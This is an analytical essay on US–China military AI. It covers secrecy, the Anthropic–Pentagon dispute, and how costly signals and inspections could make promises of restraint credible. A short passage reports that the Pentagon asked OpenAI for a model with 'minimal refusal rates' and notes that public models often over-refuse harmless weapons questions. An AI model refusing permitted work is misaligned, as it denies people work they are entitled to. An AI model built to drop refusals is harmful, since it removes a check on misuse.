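Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the AI dialogue in early November. He said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he expected each to alert the other to serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). An incident channel can help in a crisis, but it covers accidents that a government is willing to report, and neither side has promised to disclose a secret weapon that works as intended.

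The boldest claim came after the November 19 meeting in Shenzhen. In an interview with CNBC the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried his words. He described the agreement in three ways that are not equivalent:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
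- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The broadest reading of the agreement would require a person to take part in every strike by the swarm, while the narrowest would let a general satisfy it by ordering the start of an offensive, whatever the drones did afterward. Bessent also did not explain what counts as "major".

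The Chinese account is vaguer still and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

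*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements on the dialogue from September, which match almost word for word apart from Trump's preferred "super intelligence". The two governments can evidently publish matching language when they have negotiated it. They did not do so in November, which suggests the Shenzhen understanding was reached only in conversation. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but an American diplomat could not hold China to it. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could settle the wording there.

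### What outsiders can see of American programs

The United States publishes a great deal about its military AI. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, most of it for aircraft. A foreign analyst can read descriptions of hundreds of projects in the budget documents, but these also contain large entries labelled "classified programs" that give only a total. Those entries show that secret work exists but not whether any of it involves AI, and no public evidence establishes that a particular AI program is part of a SAP.

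Project Maven is the best-known American program. It began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video and has grown into the command system described earlier. In 2026 Pentagon leaders ordered that it become a formal program of record, which generally means a settled place in the budget and more paperwork for Congress. At the same time, the Super Intelligence Office, which runs it, became harder to follow. Vincent reported that the office's redesigned website dropped most of its officials' names, along with basic details about its priorities and structure. An anonymous source told her that Maven's director had left and that several other senior jobs were empty. A former military official warned that less openness raised the risk of misuse "at home and abroad".

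Other plans become public through leaks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that two months after Hegseth proposed the command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organizing it. A new command is a strong sign that the Pentagon intends to use autonomous weapons widely, but it doesn't show under what conditions a drone may attack a person.

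Foreign readers may also learn of these plans through hostile intermediaries. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Russia's state news agency, relayed Western press reports about a revised US targeting doctrine. It reports that humans initiate actions under current rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It also reports that the speed of future war and adversaries' success with AI might require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has an obvious interest in making the United States look dangerous, and its account is third-hand, but Chinese readers can easily find it.

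Contracts offer a closer view of what the Pentagon wants from its suppliers. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each agreed to develop military prototypes of their most advanced AI. The news site The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see the agreements. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes what it received, including a heavily redacted document that expanded OpenAI's contract, worth up to $200 million over two years. In that document, the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

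A model's refusals are a crude form of restraint because they hinder the person making the request. The Pentagon may have had an innocent reason for wanting fewer refusals, since models trained for the public often refuse harmless questions about weapons, and an army asks many of those. But a suspicious reader in Beijing would see a military asking for an AI that does what it's told.

It is unclear whether the clause took effect. OpenAI said it had rejected the language and that the document was an early draft, but The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then a few hours later asked The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it. American journalists with a lawsuit, the document and a government lawyer on the record could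 not immediately establish what an unclassified contract said. A foreign government would have much less evidence about the terms of a secret contract.

The Pentagon also runs commercial frontier models on its classified networks. In September 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, praised how OpenAI's and xAI's models performed in Maven. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, did not let users build agents, and that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. Such complaints might reassure a rival who thinks the whole department is far ahead of the public, but they concern the unclassified platform. Officials don't give similar details about the classified networks at press conferences.

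### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most public test so far of whether anyone outside the government can limit the government's use of AI. The company wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of American citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and insisted that the software be available for "all lawful purposes". When negotiations collapsed in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michael said that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models.

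The two sides are still in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

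A Chinese official could conclude that the Pentagon plans to build autonomous weapons, because it punished a supplier for trying to rule them out. The evidence also fits a milder explanation, that military leaders object to a private company deciding what they can do in a war, even if they have no wish to do what the company forbids. Michael's complaint that the department had relied on a single model suggests a practical worry as well. The alarming and milder explanations are hard to tell apart from outside.

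The dispute leaves fewer possible sources of reassurance. The Pentagon could not have removed a ban in a supplier's contract without the supplier's agreement. Under "all lawful purposes", the limits come from American law, which does not forbid autonomous weapons, and from a directive that the Pentagon is rewriting. But Anthropic might have been unable to enforce a ban anyway, because a company whose model runs on a classified network may not be able to see what soldiers use it for.

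### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, describes military AI as one black box inside another. The outer box is classification, and the inner one is machine learning. The system's output depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and even its builders often cannot explain a particular result.

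Suppose the swarm attacks a civilian truck. An investigator could trace an error in older software to the rule that caused it, but a neural network's logs might record only that the system rated the truck 94 percent likely to be a missile launcher, not why. Academic experts who might work out the reason have no clearance to see the logs, and most members of Congress who have access lack the training to interpret them.

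Deeks is concerned mainly with democracy at home. She asks whether citizens can be confident that secret agencies using AI act lawfully and competently, can justify their decisions, and answer for their mistakes. Secret AI also makes it harder to reassure foreign rivals, because getting past the secrecy may not be enough. In earlier arms control, a rival that did so through a spy or an inspector could usually understand what it found. It could work out a missile's range from its size and fuel, for example. A rival that obtained the swarm's software might still not know how it would behave over a city the swarm had not encountered before.

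But opacity is a matter of degree. Soldiers' minds are opaque too, and armies manage soldiers with training, orders and punishment. Repeated tests can show how often an AI system obeys a limit, even if no one understands how it works. Secrecy, the outer box, determines who can run those tests and see the results.

### What outsiders can see of Chinese programs

China also reveals more than its reputation suggests. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys much of its equipment through published notices, which researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have studied. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) studied nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020 and found purchases for intelligence analysis, maintenance, navigation and target recognition, among other uses. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul,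 Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. Along with state-owned arms makers, the winners included many private companies and universities.

These notices show what the PLA is willing to buy in public. Its most secret purchases do not appear there, much as an American SAP would not appear in an ordinary contract announcement. The notices also rarely describe the rules for using a product. An outsider may learn that a unit wants software to coordinate drones, but not whether an officer has to approve each target.

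Military journals and newspapers are better evidence of how Chinese officers think. Their writers have for years discussed "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI drives much of the fighting. But these writers are debating and advocating, and an article that recommends autonomous swarms is not a policy. Parades show finished hardware or convincing models of it. In September 2025 the PLA drove large underwater drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and armed robot "wolves" through Beijing. Spectators could estimate their size and perhaps their range, but not how far any of them could act alone, because that depends on software.

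China keeps much else secret. It publishes a defense budget with few details, and the Pentagon estimated in its 2024 report on Chinese military power that real spending was 40 to 90 percent higher. China has no equivalent of The Intercept's lawsuit, no opposition party on an armed services committee, and no contractor openly suing the defense ministry over limits on its product. In 2023 the country's main academic database cut off foreign subscribers from part of its collection. The removal of names from the Super Intelligence Office's website was a small step toward secrecy too, but from a much more open starting point.

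Americans thus have less evidence about China than the Chinese have about the United States. The gap is smaller for restraint than for weapons, because neither country can see the orders that govern the other's use of military AI, though each can see that the other is buying it.

### How each side judges the other

American specialists have doubted China's proposed ban since it appeared. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Elsa Kania (2018) argued that Beijing was keeping its position deliberately unclear. In her view, Beijing could put pressure on the United States by asking for a ban only on the use of very narrowly defined weapons, while the PLA went on developing them. The proposal's text supports her reading of its scope. China's motive is harder to establish, because a cautious foreign ministry might write an equally vague paper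 if it did not know what the PLA intended.

Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language articles by defense experts, many of whom worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. These worries give the PLA practical reasons to keep humans involved for now. They do not amount to restraint in the sense used here, because an army that holds back a weapon until it works may deploy it as soon as it does.

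American officials tend to be blunter. Trump said in November that China had no guardrails on AI comparable to those under discussion in the United States. In an interview after Shenzhen, Bessent praised the agreement on human control but also described America's lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Lora Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) examines Chinese technical and strategic texts on AI and nuclear weapons. American discussions often concentrate on false alarms that could start a war by accident, but the Chinese writers she studied worried more about missing a real attack, especially a surprise strike by stealthy or uncrewed American systems. A general American promise about human judgment would not address their fear of what the United States might be hiding, because a human commander can also order a surprise attack.

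Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) also found that Chinese experts worried about unintended escalation. Many Americans share this concern, which may be why talks on incidents have advanced faster than talks on limits. Both studies are American readings of Chinese texts, and authors who publish in China work under censorship. Some of these authors may also exaggerate American plans in order to win support for Chinese ones.

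Some analysts see value in the diplomacy. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum on the May 2026 summit, one contributor counted new "institution-building efforts to address mutual vulnerabilities" among the summit's more important results. After the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement, and argued that the two governments needed a habit of talking before a crisis came. Both are arguments for contact between governments that distrust each other, whether or not either is showing restraint.

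Each side's view of the other also affects its own rules. If Sputnik relayed the American doctrine accurately, adversaries' success with AI could be one reason for the Pentagon to adopt fully autonomous weapons. American restraint would then depend partly on what the Pentagon believed about Chinese programs it could not see. The Chinese authors Saalman studied reasoned similarly about hidden American programs.

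## Why does secrecy make a promise of restraint hard to believe?

Two governments can end up arming against each other's secret programs even if neither wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this can happen. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended.

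Jervis compares the problem to a group of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase the rabbit first. With the drone swarm, the stag represents an outcome where neither Washington nor Beijing builds one, and the rabbit represents a swarm of one's own. The worst result for either side is to have no swarm while the other secretly builds one.

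Some states would rather be the only side with the swarm than join a rival in holding back. Beijing therefore wants to know whether it is dealing with one of them, but it can't find out just by asking.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examines why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a bargain would have. Governments could share their private information about their forces and intentions, but Fearon argues that they don't because each has a reason to misrepresent what it knows. In his model, one state announces which interests it would fight for, and another then decides how much to take. If a state loses nothing by making the announcement, it will say whatever gets the best response, so the other state learns nothing from it. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When Russia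 warned three days later that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, the warning had little effect in Berlin.

In Fearon's account, states exaggerate how ready they are to fight, whereas a state that is breaking a promise of restraint wants to look harmless. Both have a reason to mislead, so a promise alone is weak evidence in either case.

Sometimes a state cannot reveal the truth even when it wants to. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russians, but they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An honest Pentagon would face a similar problem, since its best evidence that a SAP contains no swarm may be files that would reveal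 a different secret weapon.

### Signals that a cheat would not send

If a rival doesn't believe a state's promises, the state can try an action that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that this works only if trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

Kydd's model has two players who each decide twice whether to cooperate, with different amounts at stake each time. A benign player likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a partner who cooperates. Neither knows the other's type. If the opening stakes are very low, a hostile player will cooperate too, in order to cheat later when there is more to gain. If they are very high, even a benign player won't take the risk. In a middle range, only benign players cooperate, so cooperating in the first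 round proves that a player is benign. Kydd concluded that this range always exists, however little the players trust each other at the start.

People can be hard to reassure even with costly signals. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, play a two-round game for small sums of money. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative opening moves. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 percent. As the theory predicts, a costlier cooperative move was better evidence that a player was benign. But even at the stakes that produced the most cooperation, pairs of benign players both cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 percent of the time. Among pairs who started with a low chance of meeting a benign partner,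 cooperation failed in 60 to 80 percent of cases even at middling stakes.

Defense ministers may be more rational than students playing for a dollar, or simply more frightened. The game was also easier than real life in that each player always saw the other's first move, which a special access program can hide. If the Pentagon could cancel a swarm program in public and continue the work in secret, Beijing would have to treat the cancellation as weak evidence of restraint, like a cooperative move when little is at stake.

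Actions that a rival can see, such as scrapping weapons in the open, have a different drawback. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it is peaceful. He argues that this is hard even when defense is stronger than attack, which is when other scholars had expected it to be easiest. Aggressive states buy defensive weapons then too, so buying them proves nothing, and only a very large concession would show that a state is peaceful. On his account, a state can safely reveal its motives only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

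Military AI often fails that test, because a model that finds flaws in software can serve either defense or attack. Hickey (2024) adds in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it cheaper to turn civilian AI to military use, which makes a state's intentions harder to read. A gesture safe enough for the Pentagon, such as publishing the design of a defensive system, may therefore be too weak to persuade anyone. A persuasive gesture might require the United States to give up tools it needs for its own defense.

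### Costly signals for AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown's CSET, applies this theory to AI. It describes four ways a government or company can make its promises more credible. A hidden program could weaken all of them.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example for AI | How a hidden program weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public policy statement or a vote in an international body | Nobody punishes a breach they don't discover |
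| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | A large investment in testing facilities | The facilities may test only the systems the state admits to |
| Installment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing checks on AI systems or accounting for chips in data centers | The accounts may leave out a secret data center |
| Reducible cost | At once, but later conduct can win some of it back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Soldiers may use a different model in secret |

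The study covers signals about military AI, "democratic" AI and companies' release of language models. It is useful as a list of options, and it acknowledges the tension between openness and security. But it relies on case studies and earlier scholarship, so it does not show that any of these signals would change a Chinese official's mind about a secret program.

The four types come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021), which illustrates a reducible cost with a state signaling its readiness to fight. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately but recovers some of the cost if war comes, because the shelters reduce its losses. To signal restraint, a state would need a cost that it could recover only by keeping its promise.

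If the secret is powerful enough, a government may have to incur very high costs to make its promise of restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an extreme case in which AI gives the United States the means to threaten other countries' survival, and asks how it could promise in advance not to use AI this way. The paper argues that sunk costs would not make the promise believable, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until the AI is ready, and so would accept the same costs.

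They name two further difficulties. In the "power shift" problem, a penalty that looks severe today may become trivial to a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger. In the "type shift" problem, the people in charge may change, or may want more once they can have it, so a rival that judges the current president correctly could still be in danger.

Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. A secret stock of chips at home would make that loss easier to bear. Patell and Guest also point out that real rivals are unsure whether such powerful AI is possible and whether the United States would abuse it. A modest increase in rivals' confidence might therefore be enough to prevent a war.

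In their analysis, a rival that wants a guarantee about AI must believe both that the systems it knows about are safe and that there are no dangerous ones it doesn't know about. A signal about a known system doesn't support the second belief, so the rival has to search for hidden systems.

### What a rival learns from finding nothing

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States is keeping its promise not to build the swarm. It searches with satellites, spies and budget documents. If a hidden program exists, the search finds it with probability d. If there is no program, assume for the moment that the search always comes up empty. After finding nothing, Beijing should believe the promise with probability

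0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d))

The numerator is the chance that the United States is keeping its promise. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the United States is cheating and the search missed it.

If 50 of 100 such promises are good, 50 are false, and d is 0.2, the searches expose 10 of the false ones and miss 40. That leaves 90 promises with a clean result, of which 50, or 56 percent, are good. If d is 0.8, the searches miss only 10, so 50 of the 60 promises with a clean result, or 83 percent, are good.

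Whether that is enough depends on what Beijing stands to gain and lose. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 point more to Beijing than building its own swarm, and trusting a false promise leaves it 4 points worse off. With belief p, trusting the promise is worthwhile only if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 4, so p must exceed 80 percent. The turning point is d = 0.75, so Beijing can hold back at d = 0.8 but should build at d = 0.2, even though the United States may have behaved identically in both cases.

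Secrecy makes a promise of restraint hard to believe because it lowers d, the chance that a rival would find a hidden program if one existed. Short access lists, cover stories and unacknowledged budgets all make such a program harder to find, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that there is none. For something like the cipher flaw, d may be close to zero. Beijing would then still put the odds of a hidden program near 50 percent after years of looking, even if the United States was being honest.

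Seven searches, each with a 20 percent chance of finding the program, would together have a 79 percent chance if they were independent, enough to meet the threshold. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a cover story that fools an analyst this year will probably fool the same analyst next year, so the actual chance is likely lower.

### Locked doors and false alarms

Honest states also have secrets to protect, so a refused inspection is not reliable evidence of cheating. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) observe that states often resist security agreements that would reveal too much about their capabilities.

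If 95 percent of cheating states and 90 percent of honest ones would refuse an inspection, a refusal should lower Beijing's belief in the promise only from 50 to 49 percent. If just 10 percent of honest states would refuse, that belief should fall to about 10 percent. A refusal is strong evidence of cheating only where honest states normally accept inspections, and no such custom exists for SAPs. If an honest United States refuses, Beijing's belief therefore stays roughly where it started, which in this example is well short of the 80 percent the United States needs.

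The calculation so far also assumed that a search never finds a program that isn't there. In practice, analysts misread photographs and informants invent things. Let f be the chance that a search raises an alarm about an honest state. Starting again from 50 percent, Beijing's belief in the promise changes as follows:

| Detection chance d | False-alarm chance f | Belief after finding nothing | Belief after an alarm |
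|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 82% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 53% | 33% |

False alarms make a search that finds nothing less reassuring, and they mean an alarm no longer proves cheating. Once the false-alarm rate, f, reaches 0.2, finding nothing no longer raises Beijing's confidence above the threshold, even if the search catches four cheats out of five.

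Secrecy probably raises f as well as lowering d. A Pentagon that was keeping its promise might still use a SAP for drones that only defend its bases. Beijing might notice guards, a new test site and the hiring of engineers who specialize in swarms, all of which would also fit the forbidden program. The Pentagon could clear itself only by revealing what it was developing. AI may add to the confusion. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* warns that using AI in fighting and intelligence could make it harder for states to send and read signals.

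Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over time. If Beijing runs one search a year with f at 0.1, an honest United States has a 41 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm within five years. How Beijing should respond depends on how much it trusted the promise beforehand. If it had been 90 percent confident, a single alarm from a search with d at 0.8 would reduce that to 53 percent. The alarm would still be slightly more likely to be false than true, so leaving an agreement at the first alarm would be a mistake more often than not, but 53 percent is also too low for Beijing to keep trusting the promise without a further check.

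### When secrecy matters less

A rival can raise d without permission by spying. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, notes that the CIA was already worrying about Soviet work on artificial intelligence in 1964, and argues that human spies will still matter in an age of AI. An engineer inside the swarm program could tell Beijing more than any satellite. But spies are better at exposing a program than at establishing that none exists, because a source can vouch only for what he or she has access to. American officials also can't rely on espionage to reassure Beijing, because they are trying to stop it and don't know how much it has uncovered.

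A rival may also have good reasons to trust a state before it searches. British leaders presumably worry little about American SAPs. In the 1930s, as Jervis recounts, Britain and France each felt safer when the other bought more weapons, because both feared Hitler. Yoder and Haynes list other evidence of intentions that scholars have proposed, such as joining institutions that limit one's own freedom or passing up easy chances to expand. If such evidence had already raised Beijing's belief above 80 percent, the SAPs would not matter much. If Beijing instead started at 30 percent, d would have to be above 0.89, rather than 0.75, before an empty search could persuade it.

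The harm a mistake would do matters just as much. Jervis argues that states find it easier to trust when they could withstand being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what other powers did because the sea protected it, while Austria, with strong neighbors on every side, could not. If Beijing stood to lose 1 point instead of 4 by trusting a false promise, it would need to be only 50 percent confident in the promise instead of 80, and almost any honest search that found nothing would make it confident enough. A few hidden prototypes of the swarm might do that little harm. It would probably take thousands of drones to change the course of a war, and thousands are harder to hide.

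The kind of AI that Patell and Guest have in mind is at the other extreme. If a wrong guess meant losing 40 points, Beijing would need to be almost 98 percent sure, and d would have to reach 0.975. The cipher flaw may be the worst case, since it is almost impossible to detect and could do great harm to the state whose messages are being read.

Secrecy is only part of the problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Even though they know everything about each other, neither has reason to trust a truce, because nothing will hold the other to it. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies this to the race for superintelligent AI and treats such commitment problems as a bigger danger than hidden information. If that is right, Beijing would still worry about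 what the United States might do in the future even if Washington opened every SAP.

Jervis writes that even perfect inspections can't guarantee that a state will stay peaceful, but they are still worth wanting because they can give warning, and a rival that expects a warning can risk trusting the state for now. The warning is much less useful if the state can break its promise with a software update.

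## Why do states keep secrets that cost them trust?

In the 1990s Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors who were looking for weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein did this partly because he feared that their findings would reach Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him and were secretly getting American help. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

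*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents Iraq as an example of a general problem. Monitoring good enough to show that a state is keeping a promise may also expose secrets that would help a rival attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. It is the strongest argument for secrecy because it applies even to a state that is keeping its word.

### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

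Coe and Vaynman find that the fear of cheating, which people usually blame for the failure of arms control, only partly explains it. A state can prove that it isn't building a weapon by letting the other side inspect, though it has no way to prove how willing it is to fight. If inspections revealed nothing else, an honest state would have no reason to refuse them. In practice, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and which hangars are empty.

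Monitoring under an agreement therefore has to catch cheating often enough to deter it. It also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or race ahead than keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much monitoring the first requirement takes. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, a state will keep its promise when

S × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] ≥ λ × G − k

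The right side is what the state can expect to gain from a round of secret work. λ is the chance that the work produces the weapon, G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if its rival caught it cheating, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is what the state can expect to lose. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying. The state loses S if the weapon appears or if the rival detects the work first, and τ is the chance of that detection.

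Suppose the United States has promised Beijing not to build the swarm. A round of secret work subtracts 1 point from the US payoff and has a 10 percent chance of success. The finished swarm is worth 50 points to the United States, and the agreement is worth 8. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 points, and the expected loss is 0.8 + 7.2τ, where τ is the chance that Beijing detects the work. Beijing needs a detection chance of at least 44 percent for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

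If satellites and spies give Beijing only 20 percent, it needs inspections to make up the difference. If the Pentagon could safely accept inspections that raised the figure to 60 percent, any arrangement between 44 and 60 percent would satisfy both governments. But if the same buildings also held work on a new stealth bomber, the safe limit might be 30 percent, which is too low for Beijing, and no agreement would be possible even though both wanted one.

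Without the trade-off, the two sides in the model can always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon is, because the host can accept as much inspection as the rival needs. This result assumes that enough inspection would make detection certain, an assumption that is plausible for missiles but much less so for a discovery that can be written down in a few pages.

The model also assumes that a state reveals a new weapon immediately to bargain from strength. But a state that had found a flaw in a rival's cipher would keep quiet and continue to benefit from the agreement. If the flaw were also worth 50 points, Beijing would need a detection chance of 56 percent instead of 44 percent, even though this kind of secret is far harder to detect.

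### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. In Iraq, the places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for the regime to show them. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs, also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

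Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is hard to establish, because Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone and Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended. They have much better evidence that American officials read Iraq's refusals as proof of hidden weapons, even though some intelligence analysts had suggested that the regime might be protecting itself.

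Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections might have worked, since Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War with some success, but Britain refused to be inspected.

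Britain was hiding weakness. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level" that was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers worried especially that France, a friendly power, might find out and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Some SAPs may also hide weakness. If the Pentagon's swarm performed badly in tests, publishing the results might reassure Beijing, but it would also show Beijing how to defeat the swarm and could alarm Taiwan.

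A 1951 CIA report described how more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of exposing American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. A few years later, the United States and the Soviet Union reached the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) without inspections, because satellites had become good enough to count missile silos.

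The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials in Washington later realized they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants that worked on stealth and radar. A narrower set of inspections made the treaty possible. Soviet leaders also had to change their minds. They came to believe that their generals objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

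Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The Soviet example suggests that officials can exaggerate the trade-off. When a general says that an inspection would endanger the country, political leaders without access to the program will struggle to tell whether the general is right or is trying to avoid embarrassment.

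The trade-off is probably worse for China than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and relies on its military for internal security, because inspectors could learn more of what the government wants to hide from both its own people and foreigners. China might therefore refuse inspections that the United States could accept, and American officials could make the same mistake about China that they made about Iraq.

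### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Some technologies are much easier to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the differences to two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, where armies deploy it and how fast civilian versions can be converted. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes far more than the weapon in question.

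They classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Best prospects, e.g. long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with little or restricted inspection, e.g. warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection, e.g. nuclear technology | "Dead zone", e.g. drones and cyber weapons |

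Nuclear technology shows why it matters how hard civilian and military uses are to tell apart, and how much an inspection reveals about a country's other military capabilities. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and most governments have been willing to let inspectors in.

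Governments have made almost no agreements in the dead zone. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Satellites entered the zone in the 1970s, when they took on many more jobs and their military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle would never be used as a weapon but struggled to prove it. Later talks also failed.

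Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. Military and civilian systems may run on the same chips, and any sign of their purpose may be hidden in the software. Inspecting that software could expose many other weapons and products that use it. The prediction fits what is publicly known about military AI, but it goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that only improve or support other weapons, including codebreaking, so their 24 cases include neither AI nor anything like the cipher flaw. Their data do cover the swarm, because it counts as a drone.

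A technology can also move out of the dead zone. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos that looked nothing like a space center. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to monitor by keeping military models in separate buildings on separate machines, though this would also make the buildings easier to target.

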